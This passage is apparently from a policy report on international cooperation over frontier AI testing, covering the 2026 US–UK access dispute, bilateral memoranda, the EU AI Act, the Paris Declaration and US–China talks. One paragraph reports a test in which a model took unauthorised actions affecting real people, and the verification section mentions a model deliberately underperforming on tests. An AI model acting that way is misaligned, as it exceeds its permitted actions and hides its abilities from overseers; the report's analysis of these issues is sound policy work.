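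Ten days later, the Commerce Department restricted exports of Anthropic's newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, because it feared that users could bypass their safeguards. This in effect banned foreigners from using the models until the department lifted the restrictions. Later in June, the administration asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6. OpenAI agreed, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees that this was "not our preferred long term model", according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) reported that by mid-July the administration was dictating which companies received new models.

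The voluntary testing framework that the June order called for was ready by early August. Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*, describes it as a set of cybersecurity assessments that developers are invited to join. The White House planned to keep the text secret. According to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026), the framework was expected to give the government access to models up to 30 days before release, but it was not publicly known whether foreign governments would count as trusted partners. British officials did not respond to Axios' questions about this.

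### The access dispute of 2026

On 1 September 2026, Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1, a model built for cybersecurity and the life sciences. It relaxed some of the safeguards and offered the model only to approved American organisations, which excluded the British institute. Citing the Financial Times, Kelly (2026) reported on 9 September in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* that this was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of its pre-release tests.

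It was not yet obvious that the American government was behind Anthropic's failure to submit Mythos 5.1 to the UK AI Security Institute. Anthropic wrote that it was working with Washington to extend access to "a broader set of domestic and international partners". Jones (2026) reported in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* that the institute had also just tested Astra, OpenAI's most advanced model. The Cabinet Office replied that the institute was still collaborating closely with Anthropic, but did not say whether the institute had Mythos 5.1.

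On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to the UK AI Security Institute until the US government had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which coordinates American cybersecurity policy, and that a British official confirmed Politico's report to Bloomberg the next day. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that it lacked access to Anthropic's model.

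A senior American official gave Politico two reasons: the government wanted to make sure that American systems were secure before partners received the models, and the developers were American companies. The official called this "our policy with every new frontier model". The earlier test of Astra is consistent with that policy only if the Americans had finished their own review first, which is possible.

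The security reason makes some sense. If a model can find flaws in the software that runs American hospitals or power stations, officials will want to fix those flaws before more people can use the model. But a short American head start would have achieved this without excluding the British testers until after release. Experts at Chatham House, the London institute, had already questioned the wider policy in *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). They argued that tighter restrictions would not fully stop such technology from spreading, and that blocking a model just before release does nothing to slow its development.

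An accident that the British institute disclosed on 4 August may have made Britain's case harder to argue, although the official did not mention it. The institute had been testing Mythos 5 in a simulated network, with its safeguards off and internet access deliberately enabled. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of the 43 runs the model took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations. An American official who wanted to keep powerful models at home could have cited the accident, but American developers had similar accidents in their own tests.

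The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the Trump administration had dropped its request, and this report is the only source for the reversal. Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, relays the newspaper's further claims that the decision restored access to unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and that the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, had lobbied for it behind the scenes. Trump's representatives, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond when Reuters asked about the report, according to The Straits Times.

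Even the nature of the original measure is unclear. Butcher writes that the White House "ordered" the companies to stop sharing, while Politico reported a request. The difference is important legally, but it probably mattered less to Anthropic, which had lost its foreign customers overnight in June and had good reason to take a request from the same government seriously.

The clearest effect was that the British institute had no access to Mythos 5.1 when Anthropic launched it. On 22 September Anthropic also released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. In *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, Kelly (2026) counts this as the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model to the institute. None of the reports establishes whether the institute tested any of these models later.

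On 23 October, Anthropic and the British institute published parallel reports on the testing accident, so they were at least working together by then. But those reports deal with Mythos 5, which the institute had tested before the dispute, so they do not show that the institute has received anything new.

The 2024 memorandum seems to have played little part in either the interruption of access or its restoration. The published summary does not promise access to models, so the White House's request did not contradict it, though the request clearly went against the stated aim of "increasing alignment over time". Neither Butcher nor Reuters mentions the memorandum in reporting the reversal. If the Telegraph is right, a minister's lobbying restored the access.

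### The Technology Prosperity Deal

Britain and the United States signed another memorandum of understanding, the Technology Prosperity Deal, in September 2025. It was much broader than their 2024 memorandum. It covers nuclear energy, quantum technology, joint AI research, exports of data centres and AI models, and joint development of AI standards (Kirkwood, 2026, *The UK-US Tech Deal Exposes the Limits of Britain's AI Ambitions*). Companies including Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI announced £31 billion of investment alongside the deal.

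The deal stalled within three months because the Americans objected to British rules on farm imports and online safety, and to the Digital Services Tax, none of which concerned AI testing. The tax takes 2% of the revenue that large search engines, social networks and online marketplaces earn from British users. It applies only to groups with more than £500 million of such revenue worldwide and more than £25 million from Britain, so it falls heavily on American companies.

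Talks had partly restarted by February 2026, according to a Financial Times report that Kirkwood cites, but the two sides made no progress on the tax or on online safety. The United States then threatened 100% tariffs on countries that introduce digital taxes. In August, Andy Burnham's new government indicated that it would discuss the tax but would replace it only once a global solution was in place. Meanwhile, companies had abandoned some of the promised investment. In late October, Kirkwood described the deal's revival as partial and its future as uncertain.

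Disputes over some of the most controversial questions in transatlantic trade held up the standards work, even though it would have been one of the easier parts of the deal to agree on. A broad memorandum can benefit both governments more, but it also gives them more to withhold from each other. The institutes' own cooperation seems to have survived because it did not depend on the deal. They already had the narrower memorandum of 2024, so they could publish their assessment of Kimi K3 while the trade negotiators were deadlocked.

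### Other two-country partnerships

Governments have signed many similar documents on AI testing since 2024, most of them with partners that have no leading developer of their own. The results in this table are limited to what the governments have made public:

| Date | Partners | Promise | Known result |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024, renewed October 2026 | UK and Canada | Cooperation on the science of AI safety, later also on standards and sensitive reporting | Renewal, no published joint test of their own |
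| November 2024 | UK and Singapore | Cooperation on AI safety under a memorandum of cooperation | None separate from the Network's tests |
| November 2024 | EU and Singapore | Cooperation on AI safety under an administrative arrangement | None separate from the Network's tests |
| October 2025 | US and Japan | A Technology Prosperity Deal that covers work between their AI institutes | None found |
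| October 2025 | US and South Korea | A Technology Prosperity Deal that covers work between their AI institutes | None found |
| March 2026 | Australia and Canada | A workplan within 180 days | No published workplan |
| May 2026 | Australia and UK | Cooperation on AI safety and security, full text unpublished | None found |
| November 2026 | UK and Norway | To explore sharing best practice on testing | Too early to judge |

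The last column contains little partly because half of these partnerships were signed or renewed in 2026. Those with Singapore are also hard to assess because the institutes have worked together in the Network's joint exercises, and might have done the same without a separate document. Singapore and the UK led two of these exercises, and the EU took part in the agent tests.

The partnership between Britain and Canada shows how slowly this kind of cooperation can move. When ministers renewed it on 13 October 2026, after almost two and a half years, they planned regular exchanges on new capabilities and evaluation methods. But the Cabinet Office announcement describes the two countries as still "exploring staff exchanges and coordinated evaluation activities", which suggests that neither had become routine under the first agreement.

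The renewal came two days after the Telegraph's report on American access. The timing may be a coincidence, since Narayan's and Canada's ministries would have needed time to prepare it, but the events of September had given Britain a strong reason to look for other partners. Canada can offer good researchers, a second opinion on methods and a secure channel for intelligence. Like Australia, Norway and Singapore, it cannot offer an unreleased model from Anthropic or OpenAI.

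### Was easy exit a weakness?

The ease of leaving a memorandum was a weakness for the most urgent tests. Politico's report and the Telegraph's were 17 days apart, which is very quick for a disagreement between governments, but by then 40 days had passed since the launch of Mythos 5.1. The American framework is expected to provide for access up to 30 days before release, so a developer could take a new model through the whole period while two friendly governments settled a disagreement. Testers who get access afterwards can still find flaws, but users may have found them first.

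A treaty might have made little difference. The United States would almost certainly have insisted on a national security exception, as the members of the Council of Europe did in their AI convention, and national security was the reason the White House gave. The developers would not have been parties to the treaty either. Britain could have argued that the United States had applied the exception too broadly, but it would have needed a tribunal with jurisdiction, and the model would have been obsolete before the tribunal ruled.

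Informality probably helped with the repair. The White House had never announced a ban, so it could drop its request without amending a text, consulting Congress or admitting a mistake. It also had something to gain, because British testers find flaws in American models at Britain's expense. A formal legal dispute would have forced both governments to defend their positions in public, which tends to make a retreat more embarrassing.

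The Technology Prosperity Deal is a strong counterexample. It was just as informal, and the two governments had not fully revived it a year after the signing. An agreement that is easy to leave can be repaired quickly only if both sides want that and neither is holding out for something else. The access dispute appears to have met those conditions, since nobody has reported that Washington asked for a concession in return. If American negotiators linked access to the Digital Services Tax, restoring access might take far longer.

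Even after access is restored, the British institute still has to hire specialists and buy computing power months before it tests a model, and it now knows that a request from Washington can leave them with nothing to test. In the strictness game, cooperation is worth less today if the partner is less likely to be there next year. One interruption of a few weeks will not ruin the partnership, but a second would make it much harder to justify building a British testing programme around American access.

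The two governments could reduce this risk without a treaty. They could agree that American testers see each new model first, for a fixed number of days, and that the British institute then receives it unless the US government objects in writing. That would satisfy the official who wanted an American review before anyone else's. Either side could still break the agreement, but the British would know the day it was broken and whom to contact.

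## Can memoranda of intent grow into binding rules on AI testing?

A memorandum of intent seldom becomes binding itself. More often, governments use one to write guidance or try out a procedure that a legislature, a large buyer or a treaty conference later makes compulsory.

Voluntary rules on dangerous chemicals and nuclear accidents later became binding. In 1989 the UN's food and environment agencies started a voluntary procedure that let importing countries decide in advance whether to accept certain pesticides and industrial chemicals. Governments made it a legal duty in the Rotterdam Convention of 1998. The change was much faster for nuclear accidents. In 1985 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) issued voluntary guidelines on what governments should tell their neighbours about a release of radioactive material. The Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, and by September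 governments had adopted a convention on early notification that drew on the guidelines. The disaster made governments willing to act, and negotiators could work quickly because they already had a text.

### From guidance to law, step by step

If the Network's members wanted their best-practice document of July 2026 to become law, they would probably start with ISO and IEC, whose joint committee on AI includes the national standards bodies of both the United States and China. A national body proposes a project, experts draft the text, and the members comment and vote. The final draft passes if two-thirds of the participating members that vote support it and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. This often takes about three years, although a finished document can sometimes go almost straight to a ballot. Governments took this route with the Common Criteria for IT security, which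 ISO and IEC published as an international standard in 1999.

The drafters would have to turn advice into requirements. People who write memoranda avoid the word "shall", but it would appear throughout an ISO standard, where it marks something a company must do to conform.

Companies could still ignore the published standard. A legislature can change that by making the standard compulsory or by treating companies that follow it as compliant. The EU generally prefers the second approach. The European Commission asks the European standards bodies for a standard, they write one or adopt an international text, and the Commission publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. Regulators then presume that a company that follows the standard meets the legal requirements it covers. A company can use another method but has to show that it meets those requirements. The EU's Court of Justice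 held in 2016 that such a standard forms part of EU law, although private bodies write it.

Through public procurement, a ministry that buys an AI system can make a testing method binding on the supplier by writing it into the contract, without new legislation. From July 2002, American agencies that bought off-the-shelf security products for national security systems had to choose ones that had passed a recognised evaluation, such as one under the Common Criteria. Governments are attractive customers for AI developers, so the same approach could work for AI testing, but it cannot compel a developer that does not want the contract.

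Trade law can then spread a standard to countries that had no part in writing it. Under Article 2.4 of the World Trade Organization's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade (TBT), a government that regulates a product must base its rules on the relevant international standard, unless the standard would be an ineffective or inappropriate way to achieve a legitimate aim. In 2002 the WTO's Appellate Body applied this rule in a dispute over canned fish. The EU allowed only one European species to be sold as "sardines", whereas a voluntary international food standard also allowed other species under a qualified name. Peru, which exported a Pacific species, won the case, so the voluntary standard constrained EU law.

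The Network's guidance would probably not qualify as an international standard in its present form. In a 2012 dispute over tuna labels, the WTO's Appellate Body held that the body that issues a standard must be open to all WTO members, and that a body countries could join only by invitation did not meet this requirement. The Network has ten members and no public admission procedure. Standards issued by ISO or IEC would be much more likely to qualify.

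Even a qualifying standard would have limited force. Article 2.4 does not oblige any government to regulate AI. It covers products, but a model used over the internet may legally be a service, and the WTO's rules on standards for services are weaker. A government could also argue that the standard would not protect its national security. The Appellate Body has been unable to hear appeals since December 2019, so a losing government can block many rulings by appealing.

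### The EU's rules on evaluations

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act already requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to evaluate them using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". The Act presumes that a model has capabilities that create such risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The duty applies to any developer, including an American one, that puts such a model on the EU market.

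The EU AI Act leaves others to write the testing protocols. Until a European standard exists, developers can show compliance by following a Code of Practice that independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused. A developer that does not sign must still comply with Article 55 and show the Commission how it does so. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

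Under the Code, evaluations need three qualities, which the Network's guidance supports unevenly:

| Quality | Meaning | Help from the Network's guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Internal validity | The result is accurate for the test itself, not the product of a fault in it | Strong: small trials, checks of transcripts, estimates of uncertainty |
| External validity | The result is a good guide to what the model would do outside the test | Partial: advice on choosing a benchmark |
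| Reproducibility | Another team with the same materials would get consistent results | Strong: numbered code versions, recorded settings, complete logs |

Singapore's first maths score in the 2024 pilot lacked internal validity because a program had misread correct answers. External validity is harder to achieve. A high score on a quiz about viruses does not show that a model would help someone in a laboratory, and the best way to find out is to compare how people do with and without it. The Network left such studies out of its guidance, along with red-teaming and tests of agents. A developer could therefore follow all of the guidance and still fail to meet the Code, which covers biological and other weapons, hacking, loss of control and harmful manipulation.

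No developer or EU official appears to have relied publicly on the guidance to show compliance. The Code could not refer to it, since the Network finished the guidance a year later. But the EU is a member of the Network, and the Act requires the Commission's AI Office to take "international approaches" into account when it supports the writing of codes. An even simpler route is the phrase "state of the art", through which the guidance could affect a legal decision before any law mentions it. A developer that ignored advice endorsed by ten governments, such as comparing an automated judge with human reviewers, would struggle to argue that its tests reflected the state of the art.

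The Code also requires developers to bring in independent evaluators, unless they cannot find anyone qualified or can show that the model is as safe as one already assessed. The Network wrote its guidance for these evaluators.

However, developers that sign the Code set their own limits on acceptable risk. The EU can more easily penalise a developer for poor testing or a broken commitment than decide from a test score alone that a model is too dangerous to sell.

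### The Paris Declaration

The Paris Declaration came out of a meeting hosted by French President Emmanuel Macron on 9 November 2026. Its signatories "commit" to some things and "agree" to others, while signatories to most memoranda "intend". This wording is strong for a non-binding document, and the declaration contains no disclaimer.

The declaration is still very unlikely to be a treaty. Many of its promises are shared by "policy makers, researchers and developers", and a company such as Mistral cannot conclude a treaty with Norway. The declaration also has no clause on entry into force or disputes. But a cautious government lawyer would have added a statement that it is not legally binding, since the International Court of Justice found the Doha minutes binding partly because they listed commitments.

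It is also hard to identify a definitive text. Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), the French presidency's version, lists "verification" among the areas where results are urgent. The word is missing from the same sentence in the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026). Canada's version lists six governments and ten companies as signatories, while the version from the Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the UK but omits the Japanese company Sakana AI. The declaration was open to new endorsements, which explains the extra governments but not the missing company. Such differences do little harm in a political statement, but parties to a treaty could argue for years over whether they had promised verification.

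The signatories' first commitment is to establish a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. Common standards, tools and methods "would" support the framework, with a focus on hacking, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control. The signatories name the Network as a body that can help make results comparable. They also agree to "publish the non-sensitive findings of our evaluations in a standardized format" and to create a public repository, which "could" hold red-teaming protocols, benchmarking tools and stress-test results.

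The repository is the most useful promise because outsiders can check whether it exists. If institutes and companies reported their results in one format, a researcher could see that one tester had allowed one attempt per task and another had allowed ten. But the signatories set no deadline or budget for the repository and did not name anyone to run it. They also did not define "non-sensitive", so a developer could withhold its most alarming results as sensitive.

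The commitments on compliance are weaker than they first appear. The signatories will ensure "strict compliance with rigorous safety standards", but only with standards that "competent national authorities" have established or recognised, so there is nothing to comply with where a country has none. Developers will support evaluation by qualified outsiders "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and only in keeping with "existing practices and arrangements". A company that already lets outsiders test its models would not have to change anything.

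Developers commit more firmly to shutdown mechanisms that can stop a model they control, including during training and internal use. This goes beyond pre-deployment testing, which does not prevent harm a model causes before its developer considers it ready for testing.

The signatories recognise the value of sharing information about serious incidents and of "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help". Governments separately commit to offer confidential channels for whistleblowers. These channels could matter for testing, because an employee may know that a company left out a bad result.

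Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, considers the declaration too weak. Stanciuc also notes that the signatories set no shared risk limits. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the discussions, but the United States did not sign. Nichols (2026) notes in *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* that China, Google and Meta did not sign either, and that nobody has explained how the commitments will be enforced.

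### The Call for Control

On 21 September, seven weeks before the Paris meeting, a larger group of leaders called for "mandatory pre-deployment testing", which the Paris signatories did not ask for. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) carries the names of leaders or foreign ministers from 20 countries and the president of the European Commission.

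The leaders, however, are asking companies to include such testing in their own safety protocols, and do not promise to legislate. A company's own rule binds only its staff, and the company can change it.

Their request to other governments is more ambitious. They ask UN members to "explore" creating an international institution that could "set standards, enable verification, and convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". Such a threshold would give governments an agreed reason to meet, even if they had not agreed what to do next. They would also have to interpret test results, which the Network has so far avoided.

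| | Call for Control | Paris Declaration |
|---|---|---|
| Signatories | Leaders or ministers of 20 countries, and the European Commission's president | Nine governments and nine companies on the Dutch list |
| Testing before release | "Mandatory" within companies' own protocols | No general requirement |
| Common methods | Governments should coordinate standards | A common framework and a public repository |
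| New international body | UN members should explore one | None, though the signatories may explore a mechanism for incidents |
| Deadline | None | None |

The Paris signatories cite the Call as part of the groundwork for their declaration, but they left out its two boldest requests, possibly because OpenAI and Anthropic had to accept every line. In return, the governments obtained promises from developers that can carry them out. Few of the 20 countries behind the Call have a leading developer to regulate.

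The two lists of countries also overlap little. Only Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway are on both. France, Japan and the UK are only on the Paris list, while Australia, Germany, Kenya and Singapore are only on the Finnish one. Canada is the only individual country in the Network on both lists. The declaration's common framework would therefore need support from institutes whose governments have not signed the declaration.

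### Should governments negotiate a treaty now?

Campaigners for a treaty argue that the risks are too urgent to wait for voluntary cooperation to mature. The Global Call for AI Red Lines' *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025) asks governments to agree by the end of 2026 on what AI must never do or be used for. It warns that dangers such as engineered pandemics and large-scale disinformation will grow without binding international rules. Less than a month before the deadline, no such agreement was close.

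Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) propose a more specific treaty in *International Agreements on AI Safety*. They call it conditional because the strictest measures would apply only if a model proved too risky. It would work in stages:

1. Governments set a threshold for the computing power used in training. Developers above it come under close oversight.
2. Auditors examine the model, the developer's information security and its management.
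3. An international network of AI safety institutes oversees the audits.
4. If the risks are unacceptable, the institutes can order the developer to pause.

The design is sensible because most companies would never reach the threshold and a safe model could go ahead. But it would also turn a network of advisers into a regulator. The present institutes have not agreed what test result should cause alarm, and without that agreement, a government with a leading developer would not easily let foreign officials stop that company's work.

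The threshold would also become outdated quickly. Suppose that each year, better methods cut the computing power needed for a given level of ability by two-thirds. If a model took 10²⁵ calculations to train, an equally capable one would take about 1.1 × 10²⁴ two years later, so an equally dangerous model could fall well below a limit of 10²⁵. The negotiators would have to let someone revise the limit.

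Governments can put the basic duties in a treaty and the technical details in an annex that is easier to change, which weakens the common objection that a treaty would fix immature test methods in law. Under the Montreal Protocol on ozone-destroying chemicals, a large enough majority of the parties can tighten the limits on chemicals already covered, and the change binds all parties without new ratification. An AI treaty could require governments to have frontier models tested and leave the methods to a technical committee. Negotiators would still have to agree on who sits on the committee and what happens when a model fails.

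Supporters of informal cooperation can cite Abbott and Snidal, who argue that soft agreements help governments deal with uncertainty. If officials negotiated a treaty now, they might settle for weak duties, as they did in the Council of Europe convention, and then find it hard to reopen the text. They could instead spend the next two years improving tests for AI agents and negotiate once they know what they want to require.

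Downs, Rocke and Barsoom would reply that practice does not remove a government's temptation to protect its own companies. Better scoring will not lead a country to delay a profitable model.

A treaty would also need the United States, home to most of the leading developers, but President Trump rejected global AI regulation on 19 November, as Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported. His administration has been more willing to accept promises from companies. In late September, AI firms signed a "morally binding" agreement to police themselves after a meeting at the White House, according to Euronews' *AI executives sign accord to 'self-police' after White House meeting* (2026).

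Other countries could try to regulate through trade. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager et al., 2023) proposes an international organisation that would certify countries instead of companies. It would check whether a country's AI rules met a common standard and whether its regulators enforced them. Members would refuse imports that relied on AI from uncertified countries and could deny those countries AI chips and other inputs. Governments enforce aviation safety in a somewhat similar way.

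But the plan would be risky for a group without the United States. Its members would have to give up American models that their companies and hospitals use every day, and the American government has shown that it will use tariffs over much smaller disputes. The EU's approach is less dramatic and more credible for now, because it uses an existing law to regulate access to one large market.

The best course is probably to write the duties into domestic law, where a regulator can enforce them, and keep the methods informal until more institutes have used them. The IAEA's experience is a good reason to draft treaty text in the meantime.

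### A partnership of allies

Countries without a leading developer could also try to stop depending on those that have one. In an August memo, Uppsala University (2026) describes the choice facing mid-sized economies, which it calls "bridge powers". They can adopt foreign frontier systems and risk losing access to the best ones, or limit their use of AI and risk falling behind economically and militarily. The memo proposes that they instead pool computing power, energy, talent and data in a multinational partnership that builds competitive frontier models.

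The attraction for testing is that the partners' institutes would have a model that Washington could not withhold. They could examine it during training and repeat one another's tests on the same version. They would also have something to offer the Americans in exchange for access, which Britain lacked in September.

The partnership would need a binding agreement long before it produced a model, because its members would have to settle who pays for the data centres and who owns the results. A memorandum under which each side covers its own costs would not be enough. Even if the partners built a successful model, they would not learn from it what the latest American or Chinese models can do. They also might not test their own model more strictly than the US government tests American ones, since they too would have a favoured developer to protect.

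### Could rivals sign such documents?

Rivals sign non-binding documents when both expect to benefit. The United States and China signed two memoranda in 2014, one on notifying each other of major military activities and the other on safe behaviour when their ships and aircraft meet. Agreeing on AI testing is harder because a good test can reveal what a country's models can do, and sometimes how to make them do it.

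*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) compares areas by whether joint work would advance dangerous capabilities in general, help the rival more, expose sensitive information or give the rival a chance to do harm. Research on verification and shared protocols looks suitable by these criteria. Cooperation on evaluations is harder. A set of questions about building a weapon, for instance, reveals which steps its writers consider difficult, and a method that gets the best performance from a model can help an attacker.

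By this reasoning, rivals could share much of the Network's guidance, since advice on logs, sample sizes and error checks reveals very little. China could apply it without joining the Network or showing anyone a model.

Verification means checking that the other side is keeping its promise without trusting its word. In the strict-or-loose testing game, it makes cheating easier to detect and cooperation easier to sustain. Shavit (2023) describes one method for large training runs in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* Each specialised chip occasionally records a fingerprint of the model it is training, a short code that changes if the model changes. Inspectors sample the chips, and the developer has to use its training records to match each fingerprint to a run it has declared. Governments also track chip sales so that nobody can build a secret data centre.

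Sampling makes this more practical than it sounds. If a forbidden run occupied 10% of the registered chips and inspectors checked 30 at random, they would find at least one of the chips involved with a probability of

1 − 0.9³⁰ ≈ 0.96.

This works only if all the chips are registered and nobody has tampered with the recordings, which are the hardest conditions to meet. It also shows only how a developer trained a model, not how dangerous the model is.

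To verify a test result, the inspectors would need to know that the developer had submitted the same model it later released, which a fingerprint of the model could establish. The developer would want to keep the model secret, and the testers would want to hide their questions so that nobody could train the model to answer them. They could protect both by running the test on a secure computer that released only the score. But a low score might mean that the testers had lacked the right tools or that the model had deliberately done badly, and a rival government would have little reason to help them find out.

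Nuclear testing offers an encouraging precedent. The United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty limiting the size of underground explosions in 1974 but did not ratify it for 16 years, partly because they disagreed over how to measure the explosions. In 1988 scientists from each country measured an explosion at the other's test site and compared methods. The two governments agreed on new verification rules in 1990, and the treaty entered into force that December. Improved relations helped a great deal, and an explosion is much easier to measure than a model's abilities. Still, both governments had announced in 1976 that they would observe the limit, and they made it legally binding only after their scientists had compared measurements.

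### What the United States and China agreed in 2026

The US and Chinese governments reached their main AI agreement of the year at a summit in Washington in September. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House and Chinese texts, which are almost identical. The governments set up a dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits" and agreed to create a communication channel for AI incidents. The White House text uses "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term, where the Chinese text uses "AI". The Americans also expected the next exchange "by" November, and the Chinese "in" November.

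Neither passage mentions testing. Wu (2026) reports in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* that the two governments also agreed to sign a memorandum of understanding, but on crisis communication between their armed forces.

Two months later, the public statements still did not specify who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after a warning. Bessent wanted each side to be able to send prompt warnings about serious incidents involving its models, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

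Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026) reports that Xi called for closer coordination against AI's security risks and for AI to remain under human control. Bessent was more specific the next day, describing an agreement that neither country should launch a major military operation without human involvement (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The Chinese report contains only Xi's general statement, so it does not confirm that he accepted Bessent's wording.

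The two countries are most likely to begin work on testing through the incident channel. A government cannot warn another about a "serious" incident until both know roughly what counts as one, and a common definition would need some way to measure what a model did and how much harm it could have caused. They could agree on that without exchanging models or test questions. The IAEA's 1985 guidelines dealt with a similar problem, including which nuclear events a government should report.
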